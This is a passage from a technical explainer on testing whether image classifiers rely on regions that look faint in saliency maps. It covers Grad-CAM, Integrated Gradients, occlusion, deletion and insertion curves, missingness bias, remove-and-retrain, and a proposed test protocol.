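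Because of the square roots, a map with the same score everywhere would have a μ of about 49%, the square root of 0.24, so these percentages aren't shares of the total score. Compared with that baseline, Grad-CAM's maps were much dimmer in the dead zone than elsewhere, but they weren't dark. EigenCAM's were about as bright there as in the rest of the image. This makes sense, because EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps without using the class score, so its calculation doesn't depend on which cells the dense layers ignore.

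Grad-CAM uses the class score, but it fails here because it gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradients across its cells. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with value 1, and the class score is twice the top cell and does not depend on the bottom one. The gradients are 2 and 0, which average 1. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 1, so the bottom cell scores as high as the top one, even though the network uses only the top one. In Draelos and Carin's example, this averaging instead erased a region that matters.

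Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result for an untrained network with one convolutional layer, random weights and a single dense layer connected only to the top half of the feature maps. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score of any cell, whether or not it is connected to the dense layer, is at least a positive constant times the Euclidean norm of the pixel values in the corresponding image patch. The expected score is therefore positive unless the patch is completely black. With random weights, the weighted sum of the feature maps is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, but the experiment shows that the problem persists after training.

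HiResCAM had a μ of exactly 0, because it uses each cell's own gradient, which is zero in the bottom nine rows. But it makes the opposite error of leaving out pixels that can affect the class score. After software enlarges the grid to the size of the image, HiResCAM's map is zero over the bottom 61%, although only the bottom 24% can't affect the score. The other 37% lies within the receptive fields of the top five rows, so an animal's legs there could change the score without appearing on the map. The change might be small, since pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have little influence, but a blank area on this map doesn't prove that the pixels there have no effect.

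Many later networks, such as ResNets, average each feature map before the final layer. The gradient is then the same for every cell of a feature map, so Grad-CAM's averaging loses nothing and its map has the same pattern as HiResCAM's. There is still a mismatch between a cell and the pixels that influence it.

### Watermarks with and without a link to the label

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe controlled what was worth using rather than what the network could see. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection, two of them with a pale, translucent logo near the top of some photographs:

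- In the linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the third version, no photograph had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five starting points, and tested every network on all three versions. The table shows the AUROC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen dog photograph higher for "dog" than a randomly chosen cat photograph. Guessing would give 50%.

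| Training images | Tested on linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first row shows that the linked networks had learned to use the watermark. They did best where it predicted the label and lost 13 points where it did not. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three.

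Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods. These were Integrated Gradients; Gradient SHAP, a close relative of it; Deconvolution, which passes a signal back from the output and keeps only positive values at each ReLU; and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of one layer after another until it reaches the pixels. They mapped every test photograph with and without the watermark and divided the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 1 means that the area is typical of the image, and 2 means that it is twice as bright. These are the ratios for cat photographs:

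| Training images | Integrated Gradients, watermark present | Integrated Gradients, absent | LRP-αβ, present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | 1.89 | 1.11 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| No watermarks | 2.44 | 1.17 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

An edge-detection filter, which involves no classifier at all, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without it.

Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the training images were linked or balanced explained only 2% or 3%. If we include the networks trained without watermarks, the share explained by training rises to between 8% and 31%, but this hardly supports the maps, because the watermark's scores were highest in those networks.

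A bright watermark in an attribution map is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues inferred a shortcut when LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. They may well have been right, because the watermark was linked to the label in their data, but Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it.

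The columns for absent watermarks are more relevant to dark regions. In the linked collection, 80% of photographs with the watermark show dogs and 80% of those without it show cats, so a missing watermark is as good a clue as a visible one. Yet the empty area where the watermark would be got roughly average attribution. Adding the watermark to a photograph changes the network's output by the same amount as removing it, but the area stands out only on the watermarked photograph's map. None of the five methods compares the empty area with a watermark. Integrated Gradients, for example, compares it with black.

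Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with brightness coded backwards, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks did about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now made its area of the map dimmer. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the linked and balanced networks, while with Deconvolution and LRP-αβ the watermark still made the area brighter. Integrated Gradients' baseline of zeros now meant white instead of black, so the pale watermark was close to the baseline and scored low.

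### Did the networks rely on the watermark anyway?

The maps can reasonably be defended, because their high scores for the watermark may reflect real reliance on it. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, falling from 89.8% to 87.1% on the balanced images and 84.7% on the linked ones, so the unfamiliar logo evidently disturbed their outputs. The balanced networks may also have used the watermark's pixels to subtract the logo from the fur beneath it, which would make the watermark a suppressor. The maps could then be faithful even though the watermark carried no information about the label. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using maps to identify informative features than against using them to identify what a network relies on.

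The first two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with this defence, though. The watermark badly misled the linked networks and hardly affected the balanced networks' performance, but the Integrated Gradients ratios were 1.89 for the linked networks and 1.72 for the balanced ones. For both ratios to be faithful, the balanced networks would have to rely on the watermark's pixels almost as much as the linked ones do, in ways that don't help or hurt their ranking of dogs above cats. This is possible, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. If every photograph had a watermark that raised its "dog" score by the same amount, AUROC would not change. Settling the matter would require comparing each network's outputs for the same photograph with and without the watermark.

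A second study by Clark and colleagues used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, fed to the networks as hue, lightness and saturation. For the linked version, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. Networks trained on these had an AUROC of 96.8% on similar images, but only 64.3% when the same changes were equally common in both classes. Darkness and brightness were equally useful clues, so both changes should have raised the lightness channel's share of the attribution if the maps showed what was informative.

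With four of the five methods, brightening raised that share and darkening lowered it, whatever images the networks had trained on. With deconvolution, both changes raised the share slightly in the linked networks and neither made a noticeable difference in the others, as should happen with a map of informative features. Networks trained on unaltered lightness lost only about two points on altered images, so disturbance from unfamiliar input is a less convincing explanation here than it was for the watermark. The baseline is a better explanation, since a bright pixel is far from zero and a dark one is close to it.

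Both studies used small convolutional networks and default settings, and neither included Grad-CAM or occlusion.

### Tags, stripes and blur

An earlier experiment checked reliance more directly. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, classify knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of a single class. Then they added the signal to images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every class and all three signals.

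They compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the signal, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and well below 0.1 for two random ones. For dog breeds with the tag, the plain gradient's maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77. It distinguished the two kinds of network better on the hand X-rays, scoring 0.67 and 0.46, but the maps of normal networks still partly marked the tag.

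This weakens the defence of the watermark maps, because adding the tag to an image rarely changed a normal network's prediction to any given class. It doesn't fully refute the defence, since the tag could have shifted the scores without changing the prediction.

The blurred background produced the opposite failure. Blurring the background switched the spurious networks' predictions more than 85% of the time, but none of the four methods tested reliably showed that the networks depended on it. A blurred background has no sharp edges, so it would look dim on any map that mostly follows edges. A region can therefore look dim even when its content can decide the prediction, as the researchers had verified for this background.

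Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave normal models a median rating of 4 and spurious models a median of 3, so they were less willing to recommend the spurious models but did not reject them. Warning participants about possible spurious signals made no difference to either median.

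Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that existing evaluations of this kind have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. The similarity scores are compatible with that possibility. On unmarked hand X-rays, the Integrated Gradients maps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35, so the maps did differ. But a user without a normal network for comparison would find that difference hard to use.

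### Random weights and random labels

An easier check needs no planted features. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that hardly changes can't show what the original network learned. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until over 95% of the labels were memorised, then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

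The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients scores lost any relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the absolute values stayed similar. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Anyone who displays absolute values, as many people do, could mistake the map of a mostly random network for that of a trained one. The cause is again the multiplication by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which keeps the image visible in the map.

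Adebayo and colleagues also explain why even a plain gradient map can resemble an edge detector. Their example is a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In a uniform patch, the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Across an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes and the map traces the edge, even if the filter is random.

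Researchers still use the weight test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a later refinement that averages the results over noisy copies of the input. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) applied the test to SEAMS, a method that looks for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve the output. SEAMS passed: on 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions it selected for trained and fully random networks overlapped by an average of 4% of their combined area. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG16 and found that SplitLRP, a newer relative of LRP, ranked the pixels almost exactly as before, with a correlation of about 1.00.

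Passing the test doesn't mean that a method's maps match what the network uses. Grad-CAM passes because its maps change when the weights change, yet it still highlighted the dead zone.

### A network built by hand

Knowing everything about the training images does not tell us what a trained network uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which objects in the centre and at the edge of the image were both meant to matter, but the network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge. A map that left the centre dark would have been correct, but it would have counted as wrong on a benchmark based on the design of the images.

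In one experiment, researchers set a network's weights by hand. Its input is an image with patches of several colours on a dark grey background, and its output is the patch colour that covers the most pixels. To detect a green value of exactly 127, for example, the network computes ReLU(x − 126) − ReLU(x − 127), which is 1 for any whole number from 127 up and 0 for any below. Subtracting the same expression with both thresholds raised by one leaves 1 only at 127. A pixel matches a colour if its red, green and blue values all match. The network counts the matches for each colour and converts the counts into probabilities. Every patch pixel therefore counts equally for or against the chosen colour, and background pixels have no effect.

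Zhang, Li and colleagues scored each map on precision, the share of the map's total that lies on relevant pixels, and recall, which is low when relevant pixels are dark. A method failed if its F1 score, which combines the two, was below 0.5.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the actual background grey, which differs from black by only 20 out of 255 in each channel. LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, passed or failed depending on which program drew the segments. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, so it passed when the researchers ignored signs and failed when they considered positive or negative evidence alone. Grad-CAM passed for positive evidence, with high recall but lower precision because its maps are blurry. The researchers had also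 blurred the correct answer to make the comparison fair.

The table sets these results beside those of the other tests. A dash means that the main experiments did not cover the method.

| Method | Leaves the dead zone dark | Changes when weights are random | Marks the right pixels in the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | – | Yes | – |
| Guided Backpropagation | – | No | – |
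| Integrated Gradients | – | Signs do, absolute values mostly don't | Only with the right baseline |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes, for positive evidence |
| HiResCAM | Yes, but also blanks pixels that can matter | – | – |
| Occlusion | – | – | Only with the right baseline |
| LIME | – | – | Depends on the segments |
| DeepSHAP | – | – | Yes, if signs are ignored |

A failure in the last column is more informative than a pass, because it shows that a method can't be trusted on every network, while a pass shows only that the method met a fairly lenient threshold on one artificial network. The coloured patches also stand out from a plain background, so a method that just highlighted whatever stands out would do well. Clark and colleagues describe this problem in benchmarks generally and call for ones in which the informative features blend in. Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency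 Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, also conclude that existing evaluations do not compare maps fairly or meaningfully.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) partly establishes the answer in advance by placing circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes share the same set of backgrounds, so the background can't predict the label. The scenes are also full of edges that compete with the shape. But the networks are trained, so they may learn to use only part of the shape, while the benchmark treats the whole shape as the correct answer. If a network recognised squares by their corners, a map that highlighted only the corners would be accurate but would score lower for leaving out the sides.

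## Measuring reliance by changing the image

Changing a region and running the classifier again works on any trained network and doesn't need an attribution map. However, the only way to remove pixels from a photograph is to replace them with other pixels, so the classifier responds to the replacement as well as to the loss.

### Covering one region

The simplest test is occlusion. If f is the output, x the image and R the region, then

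drop(R) = f(x) − f(x with R replaced).

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks (2017)* describes a method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014. They slid a grey patch across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the patch.

The measured effect of changing an image depends on which output you record. Suppose a two-class network gives raw scores of 9 for "horse" and 1 for "mule", which convert to a probability of 0.9997 for "horse". If covering the head lowers the horse score to 5 and leaves the mule score at 1, the probability falls only to 0.982, even though the gap between the scores has halved. Recording the raw score avoids this problem.

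The result also depends on the size of the patch. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* warns that the number of features removed together has a strong effect, because networks are nonlinear. Covering one pixel at a time usually shows almost nothing, while covering half the animal at once can't show which part the classifier relied on.

Occlusion can also test an attribution map. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) cut each image into a grid of patches, deleted one patch at a time and recorded the drop in the classifier's raw score. They then added up the map's scores within each patch and calculated the rank correlation between these totals and the drops. A correlation of 1 means the map ranks the patches in the same order as the drops. The ranking of attribution methods was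 similar with 16 and 64 patches.

### Covering several regions together

A drop of zero doesn't show that the output is independent of a region, because another region may be standing in for it, as one ear did for the other in the cat detector. To detect this, cover both regions and calculate

interaction(A, B) = drop(A and B together) − drop(A) − drop(B).

Suppose covering a horse's head lowers the output by 0.05, covering its body lowers it by 0.04, and covering both lowers it by 0.70. The interaction is 0.61, so each part is a backup for the other. If covering either part alone instead lowers the output by 0.70 and covering both lowers it by 0.75, the interaction is −0.65, which suggests that the classifier needs both parts.

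Covering every combination of patches is impractical, since even 16 patches have 65,536 subsets. A reasonable selection includes covering the region together with its likely substitutes, such as the other ear or a second copy of a watermark, and covering everything except the region, which shows whether the region is sufficient alone. A test of whether the faint parts of a map are unused should cover all of them at once. Hesse and colleagues deleted only single patches, which they list as a limitation of their test.

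### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion and insertion curves cover more and more of the image in an order that the map supplies. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, set out the calculation:

1. Sort the N pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. For deletion, replace the top k pixels with those of a reference image, such as a black or blurred one, and record the probability of the class. Repeat for k = 1, 2, …, N.
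3. For insertion, start from the reference image, restore the top k pixels of the real image and record the probability in the same way.
4. Average each set of N probabilities. These averages are the areas under the two curves.

A good map should have a low deletion area, because the probability drops sharply early on, and a high insertion area, because the probability recovers early. In practice, programs change many pixels per step.

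As Schinagl and colleagues point out, both areas depend only on the order of the scores. Changing a region's score from 0.4 to 0.001 leaves both areas the same if the region keeps its rank, so the curves can't show that a score near zero means an effect near zero.

The two areas can also contradict each other. Suppose an image has three equal regions, A, B and C, and a network outputs 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. A map ranks the regions A, C, B, wrongly placing B last. Deleting A takes the output to 0, so the deletion area is a perfect 0. But insertion has to restore all three regions before the output reaches 1, so the insertion area is 1/3, worse than the 4/9 average for a random order. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) reports contradictory results of this kind from real networks and treats them as a flaw in the two measures. In the example, though,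 both numbers are correct, because deletion can't reveal anything about B once A is gone.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods (2022)* distinguishes removing the most relevant pixels first from removing the least relevant first. Removing the least relevant first tests the regions that are faint in the attribution map. If the replacement is the same, this order gives the insertion curve in reverse, because removing the faintest 10% of pixels leaves the same image as restoring the brightest 90%. The evidence about faint regions is therefore at the end of the insertion curve. If the probability is still rising as the last pixels are restored, the classifier was using some of them, or the remaining patches of replacement were disturbing it.

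### Swapping in content from another image

You can replace a region with the same area of another photograph instead of covering it. Bilodeau and colleagues have a notation for an input that takes one feature from a second example x′ and the rest from x. With images, the usual swap keeps the object and changes the background.

Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a score of 0.92 for a cow on grass and 0.41 when the cow is pasted onto a beach. Some of that drop may come from the cut edges and mismatched lighting, so the cow should also be pasted onto grass from a different photograph. If that image scores 0.88, the effect of replacing grass with a beach is about 0.88 − 0.41 = 0.47, rather than 0.51. Repeating the swap with many beaches and fields keeps one odd photograph from skewing the result.

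Replacing part of an image measures the effect of the new content relative to the old, and the new content may affect the score too. Replacing grass with a beach might lower the cow score because the classifier has learned to associate beaches with dogs, even if it has learned nothing about grass. Trying several replacement backgrounds helps to distinguish this from reliance on grass.

The outline of the swapped region can also reveal what was removed. Cutting a bird out of a photograph along its edge and filling the hole with grey leaves a grey patch shaped like a bird. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by choosing the deleted patch independently of the image and its label. When the region has to cover a particular object, a box or a loose blob is safer than a tight outline.

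### When the replacement itself changes the output

A grey or black patch removes evidence, but it also creates an image unlike anything in the training data. A drop in the class score may therefore reflect the network's reaction to the patch itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues called this missingness bias and studied it in ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). When they blacked out 16 × 16-pixel patches of a flatworm photograph, the network's prediction changed to "crossword puzzle" if the missing patches were random, "jigsaw puzzle" if they were the most important, and "cliff dwelling" if they were the least important. Across ImageNet, blacking out half of each image pushed predictions towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image missing, most of the wrong predictions had little to do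 with what was still visible.

This bias also undermines comparisons between maps. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps for ResNet-50, using eight replacement colours for the covered parts. Maps made with different colours agreed on the top-scoring regions barely more than random selections would. When they then blacked out the top-scoring regions, using the network's own LIME map to choose them changed its predictions no faster than using a random map.

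Vision transformers can avoid the problem because they can run with some image patches left out. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches this way, a small transformer's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class, and the transformer's own LIME map clearly outperformed a random one.

Transformers are not immune if the patches are blacked out, though. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete images:

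bias = Σ over classes c of p_masked(c) × log[ p_masked(c) / p_complete(c) ].

If a model calls half of the complete scans "tumour" but only a tenth of the masked ones, the measured bias is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Some of this may not be bias, because "healthy" is a sensible answer when the mask hides the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this by showing that the shift towards "healthy" persists when they leave the central patches, where tumours are most likely, unmasked.

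Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its raw scores z. They fit W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the model's original prediction for the complete one. This takes little compute and often works as well as retraining. But the correction is fitted to the original prediction even when the mask hides the evidence for it. If masking lowers the tumour score by 2 on average, and half of that drop comes from hiding tumours, the correction adds back the whole 2. It could therefore hide some real reliance along with the bias.

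Each common replacement has a characteristic problem:

| Replacement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Black, grey or the average colour | Produces flat blocks and hard edges; changes little if the region already has that colour |
| A blurred copy of the region | Leaves colour and rough shape, which may be the evidence |
| Random noise | Adds a texture that photographs don't have |
| Content painted in by a generative model | May restore the missing evidence from its surroundings |
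| The same area of other images | Leaves seams; the new content may favour another class |
| Dropping a transformer's patches | Not available for ordinary convolutional networks |

The choice of replacement pixels can change the result of a comparison between attribution methods. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) compared their method with MambaLRP on two sizes of the image classifier VMamba. Their method was significantly more faithful on both when they replaced pixels with the average colour, but it had no clear advantage on either when they used a blurred copy of the image.

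### Retraining after the removal

An older solution was to make the altered images familiar by training on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They made a map for every training and test image and replaced the top-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then trained networks from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. The faster accuracy falls, the better the map is supposed to be. They trained five networks for each setting because results vary between training runs.

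Their results show how much unfamiliar images can lower accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 76.68% accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but networks trained on images altered this way reached 63.53% on them. Most of the drop therefore did not come from lost information.

ROAR has a basic problem as a test of reliance because it measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which may rely on different features from the original. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a watermark. If we remove the watermark from every image and retrain, the new network learns to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy hardly falls, even though the original classifier depended completely on the watermark. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed, but argue that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative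 to the original model.

One of their own examples shows the difference between information and reliance. They generated data with 16 features, all containing the same strong noise and four also containing a weak signal. When they removed the 12 features without signal, a retrained linear model lost no accuracy, but the original model quickly got worse. The original model had used those 12 features as suppressors, estimating the noise from them and subtracting it from the other four. The retrained model had learned to cancel the noise with the four features alone. They took the results as evidence that testing without retraining is misleading, but that test correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 features.

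*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain (2023)* reports a persistent bias in ROAR related to how blurry the maps are. ROAR also takes a lot of compute. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning (2019)* compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, and used small CIFAR-10 images because that many runs on ImageNet were not feasible.

Nielsen and colleagues object to retraining because it changes the model, and to deletion because it creates sharp contrasts absent from the training images. They instead add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image and check whether accuracy falls. This avoids both problems, but it can't test dark regions, because adding a score of zero doesn't change a pixel.

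Hesse and colleagues used a milder form of retraining, in which they fine-tuned a trained network for 30 epochs with one random patch deleted from half of the images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on complete images, and from 41.94% to 53.97% on images without the patch whose deletion hurt most. Deleting that patch lowered accuracy by 34 points before fine-tuning and by 23 afterwards. The 11-point difference could have arisen because the network was initially unfamiliar with deleted patches, or because it learned to rely less on any one patch. Hesse and colleagues concede that fine-tuning could alter the model's behaviour, though they found little change in its accuracy or learned features.

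### Interventions the model was trained to handle

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this concern into their definition of faithfulness. They wrote it for language models, but nothing in it is specific to text. An attribution is faithful to a model, for a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement:* the scores predict the observed effects of the interventions to within ξ.
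- *Validity:* the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Their own language model meets the second condition for hidden words because it is trained to fill in masked text. An ordinary ResNet-50 does not meet it for black patches. The networks that Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned meet it only for one missing patch, so joint occlusion would require training with several patches missing. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the patches removed, which greatly reduced the bias and would cover many combinations of missing patches.

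Agreement also requires scores in the same units as the output, so that a score of 0.3 corresponds to a 0.3 drop in the output. Grad-CAM's rescaled maps don't meet this requirement, and deletion and insertion curves test only whether the scores are in the right order.

Validity is not always necessary. If a hospital's scanner sometimes leaves a black bar across the image, it is important to know that the bar changes the diagnosis, even if the model never trained on one. By the definition of reliance used here, the output relies on the covered region under that change. Validity matters for also concluding that the output changed because the classifier lost evidence.

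### Two recent applications

Two studies use deletion and insertion to support claims about which parts of an image small classifiers use. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a network that recognises 38 hand signs with 96.37% accuracy. *BarkNet-Lite* (Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes one that identifies 20 tree species from photographs of bark, with an average accuracy of 96.64% over five training runs. Both studies tested Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++, on 200 images and compared them with a random order of pixels.

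| | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs, Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Signs, Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Signs, random order | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Bark, Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 |
| Bark, Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 |
| Bark, random order | 0.342 | 0.354 |

The maps beat random order in every case, so their pixel rankings contain some information about what changes the output. The deletion margin is much smaller for bark. Ali and colleagues attribute this to the evidence for a species being spread across the trunk, so that removing any one part leaves plenty elsewhere. This is plausible, but a map that ranked the pixels poorly would also have a small margin. Covering the whole trunk, and then everything except the trunk, would help distinguish the two explanations.

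The reported bark deletion area is 0.298 ± 0.154. If 0.154 is the standard deviation across the 200 images, the standard error of the average is about 0.011, and a gap of 0.044 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the spread is over three times the gap, so the map may do worse than random on many individual images.

The random results for the sign classifier are odd. An image with a random 30% of its pixels deleted is the same kind of image as one with a random 70% inserted, so the two random areas should be almost equal if both curves use the same replacement. They are almost equal for bark, at 0.342 and 0.354, but for signs they are 0.211 and 0.605. Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred reference image, but using a different replacement for each curve would explain the difference. In that case, the network was far more robust to random damage under one replacement than under the other.

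Removing pixels in random order is also a weak control for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's map has a coarse grid, so removing pixels in the order it ranks them deletes compact blobs, while random removal scatters tiny holes across the image. These two kinds of damage may disturb a network differently, even when the removed content is equally important.

Beating a random order also doesn't show that the classifier doesn't use the faint regions. Suppose an image has ten regions. Region A contributes 0.8 to the output, B contributes 0.2, and the other eight contribute nothing. A map ranks A first and B last. Its deletion area is 0.18, against 0.45 for a random order, and its insertion area is 0.82, against 0.55. The map beats a random order on both measures, even though the region it ranks last is the second most important.

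Something similar may have happened with the sign classifier. Grad-CAM++ beat random order on both measures. But when Ahmed and Syfullah multiplied each image by its map, which darkens the areas where the map is faint, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97.4% with Grad-CAM++ and 53.7% with Grad-CAM. They conclude that the compact Grad-CAM++ maps leave out context that the network uses. The darkening is also an unfamiliar change, so some of the fall may be missingness bias. Either way, the results don't support treating the faint areas as irrelevant.

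### A protocol

To test whether a classifier depends on a region that looks faint on its map:

1. **Name the region and the output.** Fix the region's boundary before looking at any results, and avoid outlines that reveal the object. Record the raw class score as well as the probability.
2. **Choose at least two replacements that fail in different ways,** such as a blurred copy and the same area from other photographs. If possible, include one that the model was trained to handle.
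3. **Cover the region alone, then together with its likely substitutes.** Also cover everything else and leave only the region visible.
4. **Repeat each test on random regions of the same size and shape,** with the same replacement. Subtract their average drop from the drop for the named region.
5. **Report the uncertainty over images.** If the claim is about a type of network or a training method, train several networks from different random starting points and report how much they vary. For a claim about one finished network, this isn't necessary.
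6. **State how small an effect counts as none.** A difference that is not statistically significant may only mean that there were too few images.

Suppose covering the region lowers the output by 0.12 and covering random regions lowers it by 0.10. The extra drop is 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.04. If the stated limit was 0.05, and the joint tests and other replacements give similar results, we can reasonably say that the output hardly depends on the region's content under those changes. If the blurred copy gives 0.02 but the swapped photographs give 0.30, the result depends on the type of change, and both numbers should be reported.

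Kumar's digits are an easy case for this protocol. The background is already black, so painting the crossbar of a misread 4 black leaves no visible patch. A second replacement could be the same area from a correctly classified 4. The control should erase the same amount of ink, not the same area, because erasing blank background changes nothing. The network is also small enough to train many times, which would show whether the result holds for such networks in general or only for the one Kumar mapped.

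## When low reliance means wasted information

Suppose someone has covered a region in several ways and established that a classifier's output really doesn't depend on it. There are four possible reasons:

- **The region is uninformative.** Nothing in it helps to predict the label, as with a patch of plain sky above a horse.
- **The region is redundant.** It is informative, but the rest of the image already supplies the same information.
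- **The network never learned the information.** The region would improve predictions, but training produced no internal feature that captures what is there.
- **The network learned the information but doesn't use it.** Some internal features capture it, but the final layer gives them little weight.

Only the last two are cases of underuse, and they need different remedies. A new final layer can help if the network has the feature but doesn't use it, but it can't create a feature the network lacks.

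### Information given the rest of the image

Let Y be the label, R the region and X the rest of the image. The quantity that matters for waste is the conditional information

I(Y; R | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, R).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty about the label in bits. H(Y | X) is also the lowest average log loss that any classifier could reach without seeing R, where log loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct label. So conditional information is how much the lowest possible average loss falls when the classifier can also see the region. A different quantity, I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R), measures how well the region predicts the label on its own.

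Suppose half of a set of photographs show horses and half show mules. The ears indicate the right animal 90% of the time, and the tail and the mane each do so 80% of the time. Within each class, the three cues' errors are independent.

A classifier that uses only the ears is 90% accurate. Adding the tail doesn't help, because when the two disagree the ears are the better bet, with odds of 9 to 1 against the tail's 4 to 1. The tail can never outvote them, so accuracy stays at exactly 90%. With the mane as well, the tail and the mane can outvote the ears when they agree, since their combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1. The classifier is then right in two situations:

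- The ears are right and so is at least one other cue: 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.864.
- The ears are wrong and both other cues are right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

Together these give 92.8%. The value of the tail therefore depends on what else is visible:

| Already visible | Best accuracy without the tail | Best accuracy with the tail | Information the tail adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0.28 bits |
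| Ears | 90% | 90% | 0.10 bits |
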